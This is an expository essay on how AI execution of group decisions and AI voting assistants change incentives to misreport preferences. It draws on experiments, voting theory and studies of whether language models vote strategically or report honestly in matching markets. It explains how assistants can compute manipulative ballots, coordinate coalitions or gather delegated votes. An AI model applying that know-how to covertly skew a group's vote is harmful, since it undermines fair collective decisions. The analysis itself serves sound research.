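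Such a backfire could happen in the five-member group under the Borda rule. Members 3 and 4 put A last to help B, submitting B, C, D, A. Members 1 and 2 expect this and put B last to help A, submitting A, C, D, B. Member 5 votes sincerely. C then wins with 11 points, against 8 for A, 7 for B and 4 for D, although the four members who misreported all prefer both A and B to C. If people had to carry out the decision, these four could discuss their votes and drop C. An AI may carry out the decision before they can do this, so members who understand the risk have a reason to avoid such ballots.

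Automatic execution can also remove one deterrent to misreporting. People who carry out a decision usually need help from colleagues, who can withhold it if they suspect a trick. Member 3 would have to worry about this if B were a project that the whole group had to staff, but not if an AI could complete B alone. The others can still retaliate in later votes, provided the group meets again and can see who cast which ballot. Some of the reputational risk also depends on e, since colleagues may look for a culprit only after an unwelcome option takes effect. Making execution certain raises that risk along with the expected gain.

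### Exaggerating to offset dilution

An official who favours certain options gives members a reason to misreport even when c is zero. Suppose a member values A at 10, B at 8 and no action at 0. If the official always carries out B but carries out A only half the time, a win for A is worth 5 to the member and a win for B is worth 8, so the member should help B win despite preferring A. An AI that carries out every winning option removes this motive.

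The same is true if officials water down the result. In *When Moderate Voters Prefer Extreme Parties* (2005), Orit Kedar argued that voters in parliamentary systems expect coalition bargaining to dilute their party's programme. Some therefore vote for a party more extreme than themselves, to pull the final policy closer to what they want. She compared Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway, and found that voters did this more where parties shared power more.

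The median rule is strategy-proof when the AI carries out the median exactly, but not when an official dilutes it. Take the five members who want spending limits of $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $60,000 and $90,000. Suppose the current limit is $20,000 and an official always moves it only halfway to the median. To end up with $30,000, the third member needs a median of $40,000. If all five compensate in this way, they report $0, $20,000, $40,000, $100,000 and $160,000. The median is then $40,000 and the official sets the limit at $30,000, the same limit that honest reports and exact execution would have produced.

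Exaggeration cancelled out the dilution here only because everyone exaggerated. If the third member alone had reported honestly, the median would have been $30,000 and the limit only $25,000. An AI that learned from these ballots would also overestimate how far most members want to move.

When an AI carries out the result exactly, members again do best by voting honestly, but they may need time to adjust. If the group replaces the official with an AI and the members keep exaggerating out of habit, the AI will set the limit at $40,000, even though three of the five wanted $30,000 or less. Members need to know before they vote whether the AI will carry out the result exactly, and a few low-stakes votes might help them get used to it.

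### Binding and advisory votes compared

*Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits* (Carson, Groves and colleagues, 2004) tested whether people vote differently when a result is less likely to take effect. Groups of visitors to a sports-card show in Tucson, Arizona, voted on whether everyone in the room should pay $10 and receive a souvenir, a ticket stub from the day the baseball player Cal Ripken Jr. set a new record for the most games in a row without missing one. The proposal needed more than half the votes to pass. In some groups, if it passed, the researchers rolled a ten-sided die to decide whether the result was binding. Each person took part in only one version.

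| If the proposal passed | Voters | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone paid $10 for a stub | 96 | 45.8% |
| 80% chance of this, otherwise nothing | 46 | 41.3% |
| 50% chance of this, otherwise nothing | 52 | 48.1% |
| 20% chance of this, otherwise nothing | 50 | 44.0% |
| Nothing, because the vote was hypothetical | 58 | 60.3% |
| 80% chance of paying $10 for a stub, otherwise a free stub | 55 | 58.2% |
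| 20% chance of paying $10 for a stub, otherwise a free stub | 49 | 71.4% |

In the first four versions, voting honestly is always best, as in any majority vote between two outcomes. As the formula predicts, the share of yes votes hardly changed when the chance of execution fell from 100% to 20%. But with only 50 voters in each group, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

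Support was higher in the hypothetical vote, where no answer could affect anything, and the difference was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin. When e is exactly zero, a voter who cares only about the result has no reason to prefer one answer to another. A group should therefore be wary of using a practice vote without consequences to predict how members will vote when the AI will act. *Consequentiality* (Carson, Groves and List, 2013), a later version of the work, draws a similar lesson for surveys that ask people to value public goods.

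The last two versions rewarded misreporting. Suppose a stub is worth $5 to you, so an honest vote on paying $10 for it would be no. If you have a 20% chance of having to pay, the expected price is $2 and you gain by voting yes. At an 80% chance, the expected price is $8 and you do better voting no. Many participants responded to this incentive, so a yes vote no longer showed that the voter would pay $10.

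Misreporting was therefore more attractive when the binding result was less likely. The formula does not predict this because it assumes that a ballot has no influence unless the winning option takes effect. Here, a yes vote could also bring a free stub. Members who advise an official have a similar motive if the official also uses the count for something else, such as deciding which proposals to develop next. Automatic execution removes this motive only if nobody uses the ballots for another purpose.

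An earlier experiment by Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor (1998) seemed to show that the chance that the result will be carried out matters even in a simple yes-or-no vote. They had groups in Atlanta vote on whether to pay for booklets informing poor people in New Mexico about an environmental hazard. Carson and colleagues suggest that participants may have expected someone else to fund the booklets if their group did not, perhaps after seeing strong support. The results closely resembled those from the versions with free stubs.

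Advisory votes can also fail because voters exaggerate to persuade a reluctant decision-maker. Doron Levit and Nadya Malenko modelled this in *Nonbinding Voting for Shareholder Proposals* (2011). Each shareholder has some private evidence about whether a proposal is good, and a manager who is biased against it will adopt it only if support is very strong. A shareholder's vote then matters only when many others vote in favour, which suggests that the proposal is good. Shareholders therefore have reason to vote yes whatever their own evidence, and the manager learns little from the count. A binding vote with a suitable threshold avoids the problem. The result is theoretical and concerns misreported evidence more than misreported preferences, but it gives another reason why replacing an official with an obedient AI could lead people to vote more honestly.

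### What people give up to stay honest

Under the formula, automatic execution is a danger mainly when members dislike misreporting. Chen and Schonger's experiments offer indirect evidence about such people. Participants in their laboratory decided how much of a sum to give to an aid organisation and sealed the decision in an envelope. A public random draw then determined whether the researchers opened the envelope and followed the instruction or shredded it unread. People gave 25% on average when their decision had a 15 in 16 chance of counting, and 38% when the chance was 3 in 16. In an online version with about 900 people, the average donation was 18% when the decision was certain to count and 27% when it had a 1% chance of counting.

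Chen and Schonger explain this by assuming that people value acting rightly for its own sake. The moral satisfaction of a generous decision is the same whether or not anyone carries it out, but the donor loses money only if someone does. In their simplest model, people keep raising the donation until the moral value of giving one more dollar equals the chance that they will have to pay it. A voter likewise risks little by being honest when the vote probably won't count, and risks more as execution becomes more certain.

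Two other explanations fit the results less well. One is that participants wanted the charity to receive a certain amount on average. They should then have given less at low odds in a version where the charity received the entire sum if the envelope went unread, but they gave more at low odds in that version too. The other is that participants thought less carefully about a decision that was unlikely to count, but those in the laboratory spent about as long deciding whatever the odds. However, the laboratory sample had only 71 people, and nobody in either experiment voted or had a reason to lie.

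Experiments on lying suggest that c can be large. In a typical one, people roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting a higher number. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond, 2019) combines data from 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. Participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and increasing the payoffs 500-fold made little difference. If c were fixed, higher payoffs should eventually have outweighed it, so the dislike of lying may grow with the stakes. If c rises in proportion to the stakes, the formula gives the same answer however high they are.

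It is unclear how far this applies to voting. A false report of a die roll is a lie, whereas many people see a vote for their second choice as a sensible compromise. Dowding and van Hees defend that view, and members who share it will feel little moral reluctance. An organisation's representative may even feel obliged to cast whichever ballot serves the organisation best. The effort of finding that ballot is the other main part of c, and an AI assistant could reduce it to almost nothing.

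### How often voters misreport

Elections to public office have high stakes, and the winner almost always takes the seat. The best estimates suggest that few voters misreport their preferences in these elections, partly because a strategic voter's best choice is usually to vote sincerely.

Kawai and Watanabe studied elections to the Japanese House of Representatives, which used plurality voting in single-seat districts. They call a voter strategic if the voter considers how their vote might change the result, and they estimate separately how many strategic voters vote for someone other than their favourite. To identify strategic voters, they compare similar municipalities in different districts. For example, one liberal town might be in a liberal district and another in a conservative district where the liberal candidate has little chance. If everybody voted sincerely, the two towns should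 vote alike. If many people in the second town vote for a centrist instead, some of them are probably voting strategically.

The published version of *Inferring Strategic Voting* (Kawai and Watanabe, 2013) estimates that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters were strategic. Only 1.4% to 4.2% voted for a candidate other than their favourite. The earlier draft puts that group at 2.4% to 5.5% of all voters and cites previous estimates of 3% to 17%.

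Even so few misreports can change who wins. Kawai and Watanabe estimated in the draft that if everyone had voted sincerely, one party would have gained between 17 and 40 of the 175 seats they studied, and another would have lost between 20 and 45. The effect was this large because many contests were close.

These estimates do not measure the effect of automatic execution, because every election in the data was binding. They also come from plurality voting, where switching to a stronger candidate is easy to understand, and from electorates so large that one vote almost never matters. A small group directing an AI differs in both respects. Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, simulated instant-runoff votes and found that one member's power to change the result fell as the number of voters grew. A single manipulator had a substantial chance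 of success only when there were few voters and few options. Each member of a small group therefore has a larger expected gain to weigh against c.

Good information about the other voters can matter as much as the stakes. Kawai and Watanabe cite three-candidate laboratory elections in which participants were more likely to vote strategically when they had polls or a shared voting history to guide them. Members who work together and vote often are likely to have both.

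### A vote on where to send two spacecraft

In the 1970s, NASA scientists used voting rules to help make an important decision that could not be repeated. *An Actual Application of Collective Choice Theory to the Selection of Trajectories* (Dyer and Miles, 1976) describes how the Mariner Jupiter/Saturn 1977 project chose the paths of its two spacecraft, later renamed Voyager 1 and 2. The project had about eighty scientists in eleven specialist teams, which helped draw up 32 candidate pairs of trajectories. Each team ranked the pairs and scored how much it valued each one. The scientists then used the rankings and scores, along with the results of several voting rules, to select a pair.

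The teams had a motive to exaggerate, since a path that suited one instrument might suit another badly. Scores gave them more room to exaggerate than rankings did. With only about ten teams voting, each also had a reasonable chance of affecting the result. But the scientists still had to agree on the final choice, and each team had to justify itself to colleagues who understood the mission and might have questioned why it ranked a scientifically valuable path last.

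The data cannot show whether any team misreported. Walsh used rankings from ten of the teams to test how easily a computer could find misreports that would benefit a team, but treated those rankings as the true preferences. Detecting a real misreport would require a separate record of what each team expected to learn from each path. A group that directs an AI could keep such a record by asking members to explain their needs before anyone knows which options will be close in the vote.

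### Votes that a program executes

Some blockchain organisations already combine high stakes with automatic execution. A proposal contains the instructions for moving funds or changing the rules, and a program carries them out if enough tokens vote in favour. Other organisations vote on a website and rely on a few keyholders to carry out the result. Comparing the two would be a natural test of whether automatic execution affects misreporting, but the public record shows only how people voted, so researchers would need to find out privately what the voters wanted.

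Most of these votes are yes or no, which leaves less room for misreporting than a choice among several options. A minimum turnout, or quorum, can still reward strategic behaviour. Suppose a proposal passes only if a majority of votes favour it and at least 40% of all tokens are voted. Holders of 30% support it and holders of 15% oppose it. If both sides vote honestly, turnout is 45% and the proposal passes. The opponents can defeat it by staying away, which lowers turnout to 30%.

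Unequal holdings also give the largest voters more reason to vote strategically, because they are more likely to be pivotal. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023), by Rainer Feichtinger and colleagues, examined 21 blockchain organisations and found voting rights highly concentrated. A small holder may gain so little from any ballot that even a tiny c is enough to make them vote honestly or abstain.

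The most notorious failure of such a vote involved votes obtained with borrowed money rather than misreporting. In April 2022 an attacker proposed that Beanstalk, a blockchain project whose digital currency was meant to stay worth one dollar, transfer its funds to the attacker. After the required one-day wait, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency, used it to obtain more than two thirds of the voting power, passed the proposal and repaid the loan, all in a single transaction. Beanstalk lost about $180 million. The attack worked because the rules let someone acquire votes for a few seconds and execute the result before anyone could respond. A strategy-proof rule would not have prevented it, because the attacker voted sincerely for the outcome they wanted.

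### Delays, vetoes and ratifying votes

A delay between the count and the action would have given Beanstalk's other members time to react. Such safeguards can also affect misreporting, but they discourage it only if they stop misreports that succeed. In the example where misreporting is worth 4, a safeguard that cancels half of all results, good and bad alike, reduces that value to 2. One that cancels every backfire and nothing else raises it to 10, because the member can no longer lose.

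A delay alone seldom exposes misreporting, because a misreported ballot looks like any other and members who dislike the result will complain whether or not someone misreported. A delay helps if it gives the losers time to call another vote, but it also opens up new strategies. Members might pass an extreme proposal to bargain it away before it takes effect. If the AI must install a security update by Friday, a week's delay gives the update's opponents what they want, so they may drag out the process.

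A veto can make misreporting unnecessary for whoever holds it. Suppose member 3 may strike out one option before the Borda count. Striking out A leaves B, C and D, and B wins if everyone votes sincerely. Member 3 gets the same result as from the false ballot without having to misreport. Giving the veto to an outside official avoids this, but members will try to predict what the official would reject. If they expect a veto of A, those who like A best have a reason to support B instead, as they do when an official carries out A only half the time.

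In a ratifying vote, members decide whether to accept the winner or keep things as they are. This does not stop member 3 if the others prefer B to no action, because they will ratify B even though a majority prefers A. But they might reject B if they expect a new vote on all the options. Suppose member 1 values A at 10, B at 7 and no action at 0, and the new vote will end in either A or no action. Member 1 should reject B if the chance of getting A is above 70%, so honesty is not always best, as in other series of two-option votes. Carson and colleagues describe the same strategy in votes on school funding, where people may reject an acceptable budget because they expect the district to return with one they like better.

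A final vote between the two options with the most points is a more effective safeguard. In the five-member group, member 3's misreport puts B ahead of A in the first count, but A then wins the final by three to two. Member 3 alone cannot prevent this, because no ballot they could cast would keep A out of the top two.

Members 3 and 4 can do it together. If both submit B, C, D, A and the others vote sincerely, B gets 11 points, C gets 9, A gets 8 and D gets 2. A misses the final, and B beats C by four votes to one. The plan is harder to carry out than member 3's original trick because it needs two members who trust each other. That might be enough protection for a group whose members rarely talk.

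## How AI assistance changes what a voter can do

An AI assistant could suggest that plan to members 3 and 4, work out their ballots and pass messages between them. In general, assistants can help a member by computing the best ballot, predicting how the others will vote, coordinating a coalition, and explaining when honesty is best. The first three make profitable manipulation easier, while good advice about honesty can prevent misreports that would gain nothing.

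### Computing the best ballot

If a member knows every other ballot and there are only a few options, an assistant that can run code can find the member's best ballot by trying every possible ballot.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find such ballots from a written description, using a benchmark of 600 small elections. Each election has five voters, three to five options and one of five voting rules: plurality, Borda, approval, instant-runoff or Copeland. The model receives its true ranking, the other four ballots and the tie-breaking rule, and returns a ballot. A program has already tried every possible ballot, so the correct answers are known exactly. A profitable manipulation exists in half of the elections.

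A ballot chosen at random succeeds in 22% of the manipulable elections. The rate is 30% under instant-runoff voting and 13% under the Borda rule, probably because instant-runoff voting often ignores the lower places on a ballot while the Borda rule counts every place. In the five-member example, 2 of the 24 rankings worked, or about 8%. A model shows skill only if it succeeds more often than a random ballot would.

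The benchmark also counts needless misreports. A random ballot is one in 93% of the elections where no misreport can help. One of the four prompts asks the model to vote sincerely, another asks it to get the best possible winner, a third reminds it that honest voting matters, and the fourth addresses it as an expert on voting. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed the test for four models and 9,600 responses, but they report no model scores, so their paper does not show how often language models find misreports that help, or whether a reminder about honesty makes them misreport less.

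### Learning to manipulate from partial information

Members rarely know every other ballot. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 small neural networks, of 26 sizes, to vote strategically without that knowledge. The simulated elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 options. Each network received one voter's valuation of the options and one of six kinds of information about the election:

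- how many first places each option had
- the order of the options by first places
- which option won each head-to-head vote
- the margin of each head-to-head vote
- the order of those margins, without their sizes
- which option would win if everyone voted sincerely

The network then chose a ranking to submit. In training, it learned from elections in which the researchers had used all the ballots to work out the best rankings, but in testing it had only the partial information.

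Holliday and colleagues measured the average gain over a sincere ballot, as a share of the gap between the voter's best and worst options. If a voter values A at 1, B at 0.6 and D at 0, changing the winner from B to A is a gain of 0.4. A misreport that backfires counts as a loss. For comparison, they calculated the gains for an ideal manipulator who sees every ballot and always casts an optimal one.

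| Rule | How it chooses | What the networks achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | Easy to exploit |
| Borda | Most points | Very easy to exploit, even for small networks |
| Black's | The Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise the Borda winner | Exploitable, apparently because of its Borda step |
| Instant-runoff | Repeated elimination | Small gains from partial information, although an ideal manipulator gains a lot |
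| Nanson | Repeated elimination by Borda score | Some gains, although finding a manipulation is NP-hard in general |
| Stable Voting | Picks among the Split Cycle winners by removing options and recounting | Almost no gain with 11 voters, more with 10 |
| Minimax | The option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest | Among the two most resistant overall |
| Split Cycle | Ignores the narrowest victory in each majority cycle, then picks an undefeated option | Among the two most resistant overall |

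Holliday and colleagues generated preferences in three ways. In two of them, large enough networks could gain from voting strategically under all eight rules when they knew only which option won each head-to-head vote. Knowing the exact margins added little except under Borda and Black's. First-place counts were useful under plurality, but with six options they were almost useless under the other rules.

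In the third set of elections, voters and options were points on a map, and voters preferred nearby options. Even the best networks could not gain from strategic voting there under Minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle. Such elections usually have a Condorcet winner, and a single voter can seldom dislodge it. In the five-member example, for instance, member 3 already supports B over A, so changing their ballot cannot help B against A, and A still beats C and D whatever member 3 submits. A therefore wins under Minimax or Split Cycle.

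The result for instant-runoff voting is less reassuring because an ideal manipulator gains more under it than under some of the other rules. The opportunities exist, but the networks lacked the information to find them. Knowing only who would win a sincere vote let a network capture 30% to 40% of the ideal manipulator's gain, while the same information produced a loss or almost no gain under Minimax and Split Cycle. If an assistant can predict individual ballots well, it has nearly the same information as the ideal manipulator, and instant-runoff voting loses much of its resistance.

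These experiments probably understate what an assistant can do. Each network handled only one voting rule, one number of voters and one number of options, and Holliday and colleagues did not train networks for more than six options because the number of possible rankings grows too fast. For some kinds of information, an assistant could also skip the training. If it knows how the options rank by first-place votes, it can generate many random elections consistent with that ranking, try every possible ballot in each, and submit the ballot with the best average result. But in the experiments the other voters voted sincerely and had computer-generated preferences, and Holliday and colleagues leave open what happens when everyone votes strategically.

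### How many ballots a member must know

The networks accepted some risk of a worse result. *It's Not All Black and White* (Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao, 2025) defines a *safe* manipulation for a member who accepts none. Given the ballots the member knows, a safe manipulation never leads to a worse outcome than the sincere ballot, whatever the unknown ballots contain, and it sometimes leads to a better one. The paper rates a voting rule by the smallest number of other ballots a member must know before a safe manipulation can exist.

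Suppose five members use plurality voting, and ties go to the option earlier in the alphabet. You prefer Z to Y and Y to X. You know that two of the others will vote for X and one for Y, but you don't know how the fourth will vote. Z cannot win, because even with your vote and the fourth member's it would only tie with X and lose the tie-break. Voting for Y is a safe misreport, because Y wins if the fourth member also votes for Y, and otherwise X wins, as it would have if you had voted for Z.

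Suppose you know only the two votes for X. The other two members might both vote for Z. Then your sincere vote gives Z a majority, while a vote for Y makes X win, so no misreport is safe for you. The same is true whenever the members whose votes you don't know could form a majority with you.

In November 2026, Yoshimura proved a general limit in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*. It applies to rules under which members name only a favourite, provided the rule treats all members alike, elects any option that everyone names, and keeps the current winner when another member switches to it. Under any such rule with n members, knowing n/2 of the other ballots, rounded up, is enough for a member to manipulate safely in some situation. Rules that always elect a majority's favourite, including plurality voting with a fixed tie-break, require a member to know that many. So does the median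 rule with an odd number of members, if their preferences need not be single-peaked.

Under other rules, a voter needs to know far less to vote strategically. Suppose an AI keeps its current settings unless every member names the same alternative. If you favour X and learn that one colleague will name Y, you know that X cannot win. If you prefer Y to the current settings, you lose nothing by naming Y too, and you gain if everybody else does the same. Knowing one ballot is enough, however large the group. Yet Yoshimura cites an earlier result that, among comparable rules and with more voters than options, this one is manipulable at the fewest profiles. A rule can therefore offer few opportunities to manipulate, even though some of them carry no risk for the voter.

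Yoshimura's limit does not cover the Borda rule, which uses complete rankings. Hartman and colleagues prove weaker limits for rules that give points for each position in a ranking. With n members and m options, a member who knows at most (n + 1)/m − 2 of the other ballots has no safe manipulation. If n is at least 2m, knowing ⌈n/2⌉ + 1 of them can be enough for one. For 39 members and four options, these thresholds are 8 and 21 ballots. For five members and four options, the first threshold is negative, so the theorem does not rule out safe manipulation in such a small group.

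Safety is also a much stricter standard than most members would apply, because it counts every possible set of unknown ballots, however unlikely. Holliday and colleagues' networks gained on average without knowing any individual ballot. Members often have partial information, as in one of Surugue and Destercke's examples, where a voter has ruled out one of three options and leans towards one of the others. An assistant can combine many such clues and tell the member how large the remaining risk is.

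### Secret and encrypted ballots

A group can make prediction harder by hiding the ballots until voting closes. If members encrypt their ballots and several trustees each hold part of the key, no single trustee can read a ballot early or leak a running count. Hiding the ballots also rules out iterative voting, which requires a visible count.

Encryption does not hide what members said in meetings or how they voted in the past. Yoshimura notes that discussions and public declarations may reveal members' first choices even when their full rankings remain private. An assistant can search years of minutes for such evidence. Members' assistants may also see the ballots before encryption, so a company that supplies assistants to several members could learn how each of them intends to vote.

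The group must decide what to publish after the vote. Publishing complete ballots lets anyone repeat the count, but it also lets outsiders check how a person voted. In the blog post *Open data and fair elections are incompatible*, MacIver (2014) explains that there are so many possible full rankings that almost every ballot can be unique. Someone who bribes or threatens a voter can demand a particular option in first place and the rest in a distinctive order, then look for that order in the published data. With ten options, the nine lower places allow 362,880 different orders. With four options there are only six, which is still enough to give each member of a five-person group a different one.

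A coalition's organiser could use the same trick to check that the partners kept their promises, and an assistant could assign and verify the orders. Checking is much harder if the group publishes only totals, and harder still if it announces only the winner. If only the winner is announced, though, members need other proof that the count was right and that the AI is carrying out the correct option.

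Publishing vote totals can encourage voters to misreport their preferences. Kellogg Insight's *Happy Voters or Happy Outcomes?* describes research on voters who care about their privacy. They usually vote sincerely if everyone can see who cast each vote, or if the whole tally stays secret. When the tally is public but the ballots are anonymous, they sometimes vote for the outcome they consider worse, because this makes it harder to infer their opinion from the result. This combination was therefore the least likely to produce the right outcome, although it could leave voters happier than full secrecy.

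### Coordinating a coalition

Members who could not change the result alone may be able to change it together. Suppose the five members use Minimax, under which member 3 is powerless alone. If members 3 and 4 both submit B, C, D, A, C beats A by three to two. A still beats B by three to two, and B beats C by four to one. A and B tie because each has lost by only one vote, while C and D have each lost a contest by at least three. If the group breaks ties at random, B has an even chance of winning. Split Cycle also produces this tie.

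To arrange this without help, the two members would have to discover that they share a favourite, find ballots that work and trust each other to cast them. Assistants could find members with the same favourite and calculate the ballots in seconds. Trust matters little here because both members want B and neither gains by backing out. It matters more when partners have different favourites and promise each other support in separate votes. A secret ballot then makes the promise easy to break, unless the partners can use distinctive rankings to prove how they voted.

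Members can also form a bloc without any agreement, by giving their votes to the same AI agent. In *liquid democracy*, a voter may delegate a vote to someone else, who may pass it on along with their own. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that one capable agent could collect many users' votes. It also cites two experiments in which people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted and liquid democracy did worse than ordinary majority voting. If 30 of 100 members delegate to one agent, it can split or combine their ballots without persuading anyone. A group could limit how many votes each agent may cast, but separate copies of one model could still reach the same plan.

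### Advice about when to be honest

An assistant can also tell a member that they have nothing to gain by misreporting their preferences. This is useful because people often don't recognise when honesty is their best strategy. The closest evidence about language models comes from matching markets, in which a procedure assigns applicants to places.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, simulated markets with five applicants and five places. The applicants were language models, either GPT-5.2 with its extra reasoning switched off or Gemini 2.5 Flash. They submitted rankings knowing everyone's preferences and how the procedure worked. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, procedure, preferences and setting.

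Under *deferred acceptance*, applicants apply to places in the order they listed them. Each place provisionally keeps its preferred applicant and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. Under *random serial dictatorship*, applicants take turns in a random order and each gets their best remaining place. An applicant can never gain by misstating their preferences under either method. EADA, a modified version of deferred acceptance, gives applicants better places overall but sometimes rewards a false ranking.

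| Procedure | Is honesty always best for applicants? | Honest language models | Honest people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| EADA | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99% to 100% | 40% to 60% |

The first two rows compare models and people on the same two sets of preferences. The last row is a looser comparison because the human experiments used different instructions.

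The models misreported far more often under the *Boston mechanism*, which makes each acceptance final immediately. An applicant rejected by a popular first choice may find that their second choice is already full, so listing a safer place first can help. Models that did this usually received a place at least as high in their true rankings as the one they would have received if everyone had been honest.

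Misreporting under EADA often left models with a worse place, even in markets where a profitable misreport existed. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the models had misunderstood the procedure or had reasoned too elaborately about it. The models also misreported under *top trading cycles*, a procedure where honesty is always best. Gemini's honesty rate there was mostly between 70% and 90%. The models were honest somewhat less often when the market was described as being about jobs than when it was described as being about schools or nurseries.

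These rates do not carry over directly to voting, because everyone in a vote receives the same outcome. But they suggest that assistants could make strategy-proof rules work better than they do for unaided people, while making other rules less safe. The models sometimes named a procedure and its best strategy although the instructions mentioned neither. Hoshino and colleagues therefore suggest publishing clear explanations of how a procedure works and why honesty is the best strategy, so that models can draw on them. This precaution would take little effort for a group using the median rule or random dictatorship.

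### When every member has an assistant

Satterthwaite's worry about unequal skill applies to a group in which only some members have a good assistant. Giving everyone the same assistant removes those members' advantage, but the result may be worse for the whole group. The table applies the Borda rule to the five-member example, with ties going to the option earlier in the alphabet.

| Who votes strategically | A | B | C | D | Winner |
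|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 11 | 7 | 0 | A |
| Member 3 reports B, C, D, A | 10 | 11 | 8 | 1 | B |
| Members 1 and 2 report A, C, D, B, and members 3 and 4 report B, C, D, A | 8 | 7 | 11 | 4 | C |
| The same, but member 1 switches to B, A, D, C | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 | B |
| The same as in the C row, but member 3 switches to A, B, D, C | 11 | 6 | 9 | 4 | A |

As in the earlier examples, B wins if only member 3 gets help, but C wins if members 1 to 4 all put their main rival last.

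C's victory is not stable. Member 1 cannot make A win, because A would get at most 8 points while C has at least 9 from the other ballots. But member 1 prefers B to C and can make B win by reporting B, A, D, C. Member 3 can likewise make A win. Once either of them has made this change, no single member can get a better result by changing their ballot.

Members 1 and 2 therefore prefer to wait for member 3 or 4 to accept A, while members 3 and 4 prefer to wait for one of the others to accept B. If nobody gives way before the deadline, the AI carries out C. The assistants could avoid this by agreeing that everyone will vote sincerely. A would then win, but member 3 would again have the original reason to misreport.

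The assistants may do no better if they take turns. In the next table, everyone starts with a sincere ballot and each assistant finds a ballot that makes its member's favourite win.

| Change | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 3 reports B, C, D, A | 10 | 11 | 8 | 1 | B |
| Member 1 reports A, C, D, B | 10 | 9 | 9 | 2 | A |
| Member 4 reports B, D, C, A | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 | B, on the tie-break |
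| Member 2 reports A, D, B, C | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | A, on the tie-break |
| Member 5 reports C, D, A, B | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | C, on the tie-break |

After everyone has had one turn, only the tie-break keeps D from winning, although all five members rank D last. Every assistant chose correctly given the ballots it saw. Small errors would also have been harmful. If member 4 had copied member 3's ballot, C would have won at that point with 10 points. Members 1 to 4 can all still get a result they prefer to C, so the changes would continue.

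The voting rule determines how much harm this competition does. Under Minimax, no single member could have changed the result of sincere voting, so the assistants would have had nothing to react to unless members formed a coalition. Members with equally good software can still be unequally informed, because one who has worked with the group for years can give an assistant much better clues about how the others will vote than a newcomer can.

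### A system that strategises for everyone

A group could have one system vote strategically for all its members instead of letting their assistants compete. Lorrie Cranor and Ron Cytron proposed this in 1996 under the name *declared-strategy voting*. Their paper *Towards an Information-Neutral Voting Scheme* describes a scheme in which members need no information about one another and no knowledge of decision theory. Cranor (1996) explains that each voter submits a strategy, a rule that specifies a vote for each state of the count. The election computer applies these strategies to the current tally and combines the results.

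A member might state how much they value each option, and the system would vote for their second choice if their favourite had little chance of winning. In her dissertation, *Declared-Strategy Voting*, Cranor concluded that voters could then express their sincere preferences, including how strong they are, without making their votes less effective. Such a system would remove the advantage of members with better information or better assistants.

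A standard result in economics, the *revelation principle*, seems to support the idea. Suppose members of a group vote strategically, and nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. A system could ask for their true preferences and carry out those same strategies for them. If everyone else is honest with the system, you have no reason to lie, because a lie would only make it use a strategy that you could already have chosen yourself and wouldn't have gained from.

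This guarantee depends on what the others do, and on the system using strategies that are best replies to one another. Reporting honestly is best whatever the others report only if the original procedure already gave each member a strategy that was always best, and by Gibbard's theorem few procedures do. Electowiki's *Declared strategy voting* warns that the method can resist strategic voting but never eliminate it. It adds that in most versions based on plurality, extra support can harm an option, which never happens under plurality itself.

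A member could gain by lying to the system. In a simple version, the system counts members' first choices among three options, then transfers the votes for the last-placed option to whichever remaining option each of its supporters prefers. This three-option version is the same as instant-runoff voting, so the last member in the earlier eleven-member example could make X win by falsely telling the system that Z is their favourite. The member would still be misreporting their preferences, but to the system instead of on a ballot.

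Members may also tell an AI representative too little. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) models two people whose AI representatives each state a position, with the group choosing the average. A representative starts from a general guess about what people want and adjusts it as its member reveals more. If the guess is a spending limit of $30,000, the member wants $60,000, and the representative weights the two equally, it asks for $45,000.

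Explaining one's preferences takes effort, so in this model nobody reveals everything. Two members who both want more than the AI's initial guess each have a reason to let the other do the explaining. Members on opposite sides of the guess reveal more, because each has to counter the other's influence. The model allows members to withhold information but not to lie. If they could lie, averaging their preferences would also give them a reason to exaggerate.

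A separate assistant for each member should give that member less reason to lie, because it works for that member alone and lying to it about their preferences will usually lead it to the wrong ballot. But in the standoff over C, lying could help. If members 1 and 2 both tell their assistants that B is their last choice, neither assistant will accept B to avoid C. The assistants of members 3 and 4 still know that their members prefer A to C, so if one of them accepts A, A wins. If members 3 and 4 also lie and say that A is their last choice, no assistant accepts the other side's option and the AI carries out C.

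## Whether computational hardness still protects a vote

An AI assistant can search for an insincere ballot that gets a voter a better result, so computational hardness protects a vote only if the search is too hard for software as well as people. It doesn't protect a small group choosing from a short list of options. Its protection for larger votes is less certain, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the search may still be quick on an ordinary set of ballots.

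### How the number of ballots grows

A member who ranks m options has m! possible ballots, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to m. The table shows how long a program would take to try them all at a million a second. The last column gives 1.62 to the power m, which is how the worst-case work grows in Conitzer and colleagues' method for manipulating instant-runoff voting.

| Options | Possible rankings | Time to try them all | 1.62 to the power m |
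|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | Far less than a second | 11 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.04 seconds | 47 |
| 10 | 3.6 million | 4 seconds | About 120 |
| 12 | 479 million | 8 minutes | About 330 |
| 15 | 1.3 trillion | 15 days | About 1,400 |
| 20 | 2.4 billion billion | 77,000 years | About 15,000 |

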